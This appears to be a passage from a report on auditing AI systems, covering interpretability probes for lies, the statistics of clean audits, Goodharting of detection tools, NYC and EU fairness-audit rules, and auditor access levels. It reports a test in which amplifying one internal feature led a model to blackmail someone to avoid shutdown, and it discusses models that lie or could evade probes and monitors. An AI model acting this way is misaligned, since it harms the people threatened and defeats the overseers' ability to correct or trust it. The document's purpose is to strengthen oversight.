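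A cut-off that works for one kind of lie may fail for another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on some kinds of lie and tested them on others. Detectors that could read more of the model's layers did not always do better on the unfamiliar kinds. The lies came from Liars' Bench, whose creators had found that existing detectors consistently fail on certain types, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie, which is when an auditor most needs a tool that reads internals.

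### From a reading to a cause

An accurate reading of a model's internals may have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation. In an example from Anthropic, a model was asked about the colour of grass, and two features that appeared to represent "green" were active. Both responded to similar passages and promoted similar words, but only one changed the answer when suppressed, from "green" to "red". The other mainly concerned green as a numerical colour code. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

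The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promoted and the later features it influenced. Even with this information, a good description of a feature was a poor substitute for testing its effect experimentally.

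The same problem came up in an audit setting. Anthropic found several features related to desperation and tested them in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses. Amplifying one of the features led it to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail. To show that it caused a particular act of blackmail, an auditor would need to find a case where the model blackmailed someone without any interference, then suppress the feature and see whether the blackmail stopped.

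If suppression changes nothing, the auditor learns less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that neural networks often have more than one sufficient internal cause of the same result. A behaviour can therefore continue after the auditor suppresses one of its causes.

The experiment should end in behaviour that other people can observe and check without trusting the tool. In the invented audit of the customer-service assistant, anyone could compare the replies with and without the cancellation fee. But Anthropic concedes that nobody can directly check whether a verbalizer's explanation of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation really encodes.

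For this reason, auditors also need a second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the case studies from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. A second method can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two probes each catch 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. If the auditor keeps only the transcripts that both probes flag, the false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the catch rate falls from 90% to 81%. In the earlier example, roughly 50 alarms would remain, and about 80% of them would be correct, compared with 4% for one probe.

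The errors of different audit tools are usually related. Two probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, and an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder may both start as copies of the audited model. If double negatives trigger false positives in both tools, their agreement adds almost no evidence. A probe and a test with an edited prompt make a better pair, because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

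### What a clean audit is worth

When an audit finds nothing, the reader needs to know how often it would have found a fault if there had been one. Auditors can estimate this rate only by running the same procedure on models with planted faults.

These trials have to be blind, since an auditor who knows the answer will tend to adjust the tools until they produce it. Taylor and colleagues ran their practice game partly to check whether information could leak to the detecting team. In the main game, they withheld the team's first-phase results because the second phase used the same five models.

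Bayes' rule shows how the catch rate affects the value of a clean result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a hidden fault before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If *c* is the catch rate, the chance of a fault after a clean audit is:

P(fault | clean) = 0.1 × (1 − *c*) / [0.1 × (1 − *c*) + 0.9]

If 100 out of 1,000 models have a fault, an audit with a 22% catch rate finds 22 of them. The other 78 are among the 978 models that pass, so a model that passes still has an 8.0% chance of having a fault (78/978). With a 90% catch rate, only 10 of the 910 models that pass are faulty, or 1.1%. The weaker audit lowers the estimated chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.0%, even though its report may use exactly the same words as the stronger one's.

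The chance of a fault after a clean result also depends on the estimate before the audit. If that estimate was 50%, the chance falls to 44% after a clean result from the weaker audit and to 9% after one from the stronger.

Small trials leave the catch rate uncertain. If an auditor finds nine of ten planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. At 55%, the 1.1% in the example rises to 4.8%.

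AuditBench reports an average success rate of about 22% on the hardest models, but a real auditor who reported only well-supported faults might catch far fewer. Every AuditBench run ends with ten guesses, most of them wrong, so a run always includes false alarms and never reports that a model has no faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the headline rates, so some scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar models.

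An average catch rate can also hide faults that the audit never finds. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and the audit always catches them, but it always misses the rest. The average catch rate is 50%, so if the chance of a fault was 10% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 5.3%. If each audit had a 50% chance of catching any given fault, a second clean result would lower it to 2.7%. But here repeating the audit leaves it at 5.3%, because any remaining fault is of the kind the audit misses. This is a realistic concern because AuditBench's rates vary widely between behaviours. An auditor should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of fault and use the one that matches the claim.

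Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that the tools can demonstrate misalignment, but *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that "failure to do so tells us little". The arithmetic supports him at the catch rates anyone can currently defend. His claim would no longer hold if auditors could show high catch rates for the faults that matter, but nobody has yet done so for faults that arise on their own.

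### Training against the auditor's tools

A measured catch rate stays valid only if the developer has not trained the model to do well on the tool. Suppose a model tells 1,000 lies in a set of conversations and a probe detects 900. The developer then trains the model to get lower scores from the probe, and afterwards the probe detects nothing. The model may have become honest, or the training may have removed only the 900 lies the probe could detect and left the other 100. In the second case, the probe's catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero, so a clean result would leave a 10% chance of a fault at 10%. The auditor can't distinguish the two cases from the probe's scores, which look the same in both.

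The developer may also weaken a tool without using it in training. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest deception score, it has selected partly for low deception and partly for deception that the probe misses. Choosing once from ten versions does much less damage than training against the probe for thousands of steps, but the auditor still needs to know about it.

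This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the risks of contamination or "Goodharting" in training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They see written reasoning as a useful but fragile way to watch for misbehaviour, and ask developers to consider how their decisions could affect it.

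A good audit report should therefore list every interpretability tool that the developer used to train the model or to choose between versions. It is safer still if the auditor keeps some probes and test cases that the developer has never seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend more generally that auditors protect their criteria against gaming. Secrecy is not a complete defense, because people can defeat detectors that read a model's internals, and a model might in principle learn to do so as a side effect of other training.

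### Whether to rely on the tools now

The best argument for using these tools now is that the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully to work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less about newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also need to find out why models have behaved badly in real incidents, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the models at the time.

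Companies already use some of these tools. Lindsey reports that tools for putting activations into words underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed activation probes to detect misuse. Anthropic's probes target requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and Google DeepMind's target requests for help with cyberattacks. The review describes such probes as a practical, deployed part of safety systems that balances cost and robustness well.

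But this record gives only limited support to audits of a model's own motives. A company can test a misuse probe on many requests that people agree are harmful, but examples of a model's hidden motives are scarce and hard to label. The same review notes that neither company's work addresses misalignment, including the possibility that training teaches a model to evade a probe. Other safeguards may also catch what a monitor misses, whereas an audit finding that a model is free of a fault has no such backup unless the auditor also used other methods.

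Lindsey considers the tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement carries some weight because Lindsey's team builds the tools and has reason to think well of them. The UK AI Security Institute is similarly cautious. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits, and adds that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

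In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda criticises the popular argument that only interpretability can show whether a model is safe, because a deceptive model can produce whatever output its examiners want, but faking its internal processes should be much harder. He used to believe this, but now objects that people who make the argument hold output-based tests to a high standard while assuming that interpretability has no equally serious problems. He still thinks that helping with the systems that exist before superintelligence would be enough to justify investing in interpretability. His team at Google DeepMind has changed direction in a similar way to Anthropic. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

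Both sides of this argument can be right, because they are mostly talking about different uses. An auditor can use an interpretability tool today to find suspicious cases and suggest experiments. If an experiment then confirms a fault in the model's behaviour, the finding no longer depends much on how reliable the tool was. For now, reading internals can justify failing a model far more easily than passing one, because a pass depends entirely on how much the audit would have missed.

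### Reporting the evidence

Readers can judge a finding only if the report also includes the searches that found nothing. If an auditor tries 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will raise a false alarm. Reporting only that probe makes a chance result look like a discovery. Leaving out failed searches is just as misleading in a clean report, because readers can't tell which faults the auditor looked for. Each null result should come with the size of the search and the share of planted faults it caught. The contract usually determines whether the auditor may publish null results.

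Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, a format that gives this information a fixed place. They based the template on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It has six features to report and three principles that apply throughout: justify the choices made, state the assumptions and acknowledge the limitations. The table gives each feature's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, across the 20 reports they examined, and adds what an auditor of model internals might enter.

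| Feature | Average score | Possible entry for an audit of internals |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 | Experience with the tools, previous audits |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | Exact model version, the claim, when the result expires |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | Layers, cut-offs, controls, false positive and catch rates |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | Activations or weights, computing power, hours, safeguards on or off |
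| Integrity | 0.15 | Who chose the auditor and who paid |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | Who checked the analysis, how to report an error |

None of the 20 reports covered access and resources comprehensively, and 13 gave no information on them. The seven reports by Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, all outside evaluators, scored 0 for integrity. Among the three principles, assumptions scored lowest, at 0.56. This is a serious gap for audits of internals, which depend heavily on assumptions, such as that a probe will work on lies unlike its training examples.

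The expiry entry deserves more attention. Staufer and colleagues suggest that a result could become obsolete after substantial fine-tuning, a change to the system's components or a new use. Brundage and colleagues go further and want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, further training can shift the activations on which a probe's cut-off depends.

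Audit cards measure how much an audit discloses rather than how good it is. A report can earn full marks for the item on independent review if it states that there was none and justifies this. The format also doesn't require a catch rate, so a complete card could still describe an audit that would miss most faults. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a later format that links the written report to test-run data and benchmark information, and adds continuous monitoring of how well developers report. This format is deliberately a permissive standard rather than a checklist, which may help it spread but lets auditors omit the numbers readers need most.

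## Audits of hiring, lending and other decision systems

A system that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications usually produces one score or decision per person. The harm is often a gap between groups, such as women reaching the interview stage less often than men, and auditors can find this gap in the records of ordinary decisions. Auditors of a frontier model, by contrast, may have to search for a fault that appears in one conversation in thousands.

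*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to calculate an impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a hiring tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This guideline, the four-fifths rule, is not the legal standard for discrimination.

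The ratio can reveal a gap but not its cause. Auditors usually look for the cause with feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs that produced it, such as income or postcode. Unlike a language model's activations, these inputs already have names, so the auditor doesn't have to work out what they represent.

### How feature attribution works

A common method uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a feature *i*, it is:

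φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the features in *S*, so the last bracket is the change in output when *i* is added. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding a feature, taken over all orderings of the features.

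For a loan model with two features, the outputs for one applicant might be:

| Features the model has | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Adding income first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.50, a change of 0.20. Adding it after postcode raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.70, a change of 0.30. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.25. Postcode adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the total rise from 0.30 to 0.70.

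A real lending model can't run without an income value, so the software usually fills the gap with other applicants' incomes and averages the results. The 0.30 is therefore roughly the average approval probability in the whole applicant pool. The software also has to limit the number of calculations, because 20 features form about a million sets. It commonly does this by using a random sample of the sets.

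An auditor who can run a model on inputs of their choosing can calculate Shapley values without seeing inside it. Other attribution methods use gradients and need white-box access. Both kinds describe how the output depends on the inputs, but not the computation in between.

### Finding a proxy for a protected trait

A model that never receives an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently by using a proxy, an input that carries much of the same information. In a segregated city, for example, postcode is a proxy for race.

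Attribution can help auditors find proxies because each applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between that applicant's score and a shared baseline. The gap between two groups' average scores therefore equals the sum of the gaps in their average Shapley values. For example, a hypothetical lender's model might give white applicants an average approval probability of 0.60 and Black applicants 0.42. Attribution might assign 0.12 of the 0.18 gap to postcode, 0.05 to income and 0.01 to everything else. Comparing outcomes would show the gap, but not that two thirds of it came through postcode.

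The auditor then needs to run an experiment, as with a probe's flag. The auditor can check how well postcode predicts race among the applicants, then have the lender retrain the model without postcode. If the gap shrinks a lot and the model predicts repayment almost as well as before, the lender will find it hard to justify using postcode. If the predictions get much worse, the lender has an argument for keeping it. The auditor cannot use attribution to decide whether that argument is good enough, because that is a legal and moral question.

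### Correlated features and conflicting methods

Attribution becomes ambiguous when two features carry the same information. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every applicant with a favoured postcode lives in an area with high house prices, every other applicant lives in an area with low ones, and the two groups are equal in size. The model uses only the postcode, and gives the first group a probability of 0.70 and the second 0.30. The average is 0.50, so the attribution for an applicant in the first group must account for a rise of 0.20.

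One version of the Shapley method fills in a missing feature with values from random applicants. It attributes the whole 0.20 to postcode and nothing to house prices. This shows which features the model uses, but it relies partly on testing applicants who don't exist, with a favoured postcode and cheap houses nearby. Another version uses only values that fit the features already known. Because house prices reveal the postcode, each feature gets 0.10, even though the model never uses house prices. This version shows what information the scores reflect, but it can make an unused feature look important.

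Correlated features can also hide a proxy. If the lender replaces postcode with ten closely related measures of the neighbourhood, postcode's 0.12 share of the gap may split into ten shares of about 0.012, each small enough to overlook. An auditor can prevent this by treating the ten measures as one feature.

Methods can disagree even when the features are unrelated. In the loan example, measuring how far the approval probability falls when each feature is removed from the full model gives 0.30 for income and 0.20 for postcode, which add up to more than the total rise. Measuring what each feature adds on its own gives 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to less. Both results are correct, but they measure slightly different things. A lender who wants postcode to look unimportant could report the 0.10 and leave out the 0.15 and the 0.20, so the audit plan should name the method before anyone sees the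 results.

### Fairwashing

A more serious problem arises when the audited company supplies the explanations itself. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title term to mean promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Using models trained on real-world data, they showed that an explanation can closely match an unfair model's decisions yet look considerably fairer than the model is.

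An explanation that closely matches a model's decisions can still mislead an auditor, because the few decisions it gets wrong may be the ones that matter. For example, an explanation that matches 950 of 1,000 decisions is 95% accurate. But if 200 of the applicants belong to a minority, and all 50 mismatches are minority applicants whom the model refused and the explanation would have approved, the explanation overstates that group's approval rate by 25 percentage points.

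Checking the explanation on new applicants may not expose the deception. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading explanations can also fit decisions about people outside the group they were made for, and can carry over to other models. They conclude that detection will be difficult in practice. They propose measuring the risk by how widely unfairness varies among the explanations that closely match a model. If some of these explanations look fair and others very unfair, an auditor can infer little about the model's fairness from a close match.

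An auditor should therefore treat a company's explanation as a claim to test. It is safest to measure the outcome gap from the actual decisions and calculate attributions independently on the model in use. This still depends on the company answering the auditor's queries honestly. Goyal and colleagues found that outputs were nearly enough to measure a fairness gap, but that detecting substituted answers required access to internals.

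### New York City's bias audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City as the first place in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began in July 2023.

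For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. These rows come from a worked example in the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
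| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is based on 17 people, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also have left that ratio out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

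For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss a large gap. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and all of them are men.

An auditor can do these calculations without examining the model's internals or even running it. They need only a list of applicants with their sex, race and result. Such an audit can't identify proxies for sex or race, and it doesn't cover other traits, such as age or disability.

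The audit also has no pass mark. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department enforces the law but does not approve auditors. These exercises are closer to measurements than audits under Lam and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires an audit to end in an outcome such as pass or fail.

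### What reviewers found in New York

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The other companies may not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing audit may mean either that an employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply.

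At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparing groups by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Since an audit can include more than a dozen groups, some of them tiny, a single low ratio may be due to chance.

The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%. The first group's impact ratio is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all belonged to this group, its true selection rate could be between 45/150 and 95/150, and its impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios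 could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and when they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The law allows invented test data if there are too few real records, and one auditor used a random-number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Auditors can also pool records from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

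Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill this gap, and had received few complaints. The low number of complaints is not very reassuring, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

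An employer that uses an unaudited tool risks a fine of up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day counted separately. Fines for a full year could total about $546,500. But publishing a low impact ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, so while enforcement is weak, an employer can be safer deciding that the law does not apply.

This may be changing. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement now that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

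### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market, a procedure called conformity assessment. Euronews (2025) reported that high-risk uses include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of hiring and credit systems assess their own systems, so this is not a third-party audit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the kinds of system that outside assessment bodies can apply to assess. The list includes AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and biometric systems, such as those that recognise emotions, but not hiring or credit systems.

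As of December 2026, developers do not yet have to carry out these assessments. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay does not extend to the Act's other obligations, including separate rules for general-purpose models.

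Many systems may avoid assessment for much longer. If a developer puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the requirements will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Developers can keep selling the same model after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but tools used by private employers have no such deadline.

The amendment may still make bias easier to measure. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Many of New York's audits were inconclusive because they lacked such data, but the amendment does not require applicants to disclose it.

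## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

An auditor in New York can calculate impact ratios from a list of applicants and results, but finding out whether a language model is lying may require its activations, which developers are much less willing to share. They have some reason to be reluctant. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or train a competing model, and deeper access exposes more. Auditors and developers therefore need to know how much access a particular audit requires, and whether more data or computing power can replace what the developer withholds.

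### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels of access. They had in mind tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but their framework also suits other audits of frontier models.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
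|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, chain of thought, snapshots from training, a helpful-only version, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the software picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct use of the filters |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded, subjects of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and selection methods |
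| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings, connections to tools and data | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
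| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 1 access for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the audit's result. They believe the levels match the EU Code of Practice's terms for "appropriate" access, and they think developers can clearly provide level 2 today.

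The step from level 2 to level 3 is the important one for an audit of internals. An evaluator at level 2 can fine-tune the model but can't build a probe or use an activation verbalizer. Both require reading activations, which level 2 excludes even though the paper's broader list of access methods classes it as grey-box access.

Some kinds of access save time. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 2% of the time, and an evaluator wants to measure that rate. In 100 attempts, the evaluator could easily get anywhere from zero to five yeses. With token probabilities, the evaluator can read the 2% from a single query. Deeper access can therefore partly make up for a short deadline, but Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can generally replace another. A backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even if the evaluator has the whole training set.

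### What evaluators receive in practice

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Brundage and colleagues wrote in the same month that evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to model internals, training data or even chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues, however, had already seen some improvement in access to chain of thought, and later practice supports that observation.

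One example is the June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version. It also provided the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide for its coding software, and answers to a questionnaire. METR lists no access to activations, so its access was close to level 1.

METR estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and based its conclusions about the model's capabilities partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores helped where more queries to the model might not have. METR also warned that future models could learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring,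 and that checking for this "requires deep access to internal systems", which evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release tests.

Evaluators also get little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
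|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These cases may not be typical, because many developers disclose no figure. But even METR's three weeks was less than 20 business days. The longest continuous access one developer gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

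Four people working eight-hour days put in 96 hours over three days, far fewer than the 160 hours that were not enough in the UK institute's own sandbagging game. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

A developer can also stop giving auditors access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it first, although similar US organisations did get access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Anthropic reported that METR did test the model. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute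 would not get to test new models from either company. The exclusion may not have lasted, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists UK institute testing in the contents of Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2.

### Measuring what each resource buys

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to see how much each resource improves an audit. They set up audits in which they already knew the right answer and, for each one, trained a small neural network to work it out from what an auditor could see. They varied three resources together:

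- **Access:** the model's output, then its raw score or token probabilities, then the activations of successive hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data:** the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Computing power:** the size of the auditor's network, from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable weights.

The researchers trained 64 networks for each combination, each with different random choices, and tested them on new cases. Then they drew curves through the combinations that did equally well. For example, if 1,000 queries without activations did as well as 100 with them, an auditor could make up for missing activations with more queries. If no number of queries was enough, data could not replace access. The results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with each combination, because a better-designed network might do more with the same resources.

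### Fairness gaps

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others to vary its size. The auditor's network received 4 to 100 queries and each classifier's responses to them.

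Access to internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the network was reasonably large. The small benefit from access makes sense because the gap between groups depends only on the model's outputs. If an auditor compares the averages for two people from each group, and the model approves about half of each group, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.5. Reading the activations for those four people does not make them more representative. With 50 people from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.1.

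A city or regulator that wants to know whether a hiring tool favours one group should therefore ask for more records before asking for the model's internals. Access to the internals might still help explain a gap between groups, but this experiment did not test that.

### Substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender, for example, might give the result for one applicant when asked about another. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers. They made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

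An auditor who saw only the prediction did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of how much data or computing power they had. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

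Access was therefore essential but did not make detection reliable. Even with every layer visible, the average gains add up to an AUROC of only about 0.69. Detection also depended on how carefully the developer chose the substitute. When Goyal and colleagues chose one without matching its confidence, the raw score alone gave nearly perfect detection.

The experiment also tested only one kind of cheating, in which the developer runs the right model on the wrong input. A developer could instead run a different, fairer model and return that model's activations. Reading more layers might not expose this. A secure enclave, which is hardware that can prove what code it ran, addresses the problem more directly.

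### Lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The auditor's network received the question and reply but not the system prompt.

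Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on 3,000 transcripts. The table shows the combined effect of access and data. Its first figure is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17 from adding transcripts.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
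|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with activations from a single layer did slightly better than one without them who had thirty times as many transcripts. Given one lie and one honest reply, the auditor with activations ranked them wrongly in 8% of pairs, compared with 10% for the other. On this task, activations would add little for an auditor with plenty of labelled lies but much more for one with few, and examples of natural lies are scarce.

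The value of access also varied by model. The AUROC from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the exception to the general pattern, since access to deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing layers. A rule based on one model could therefore give auditors too little access to another.

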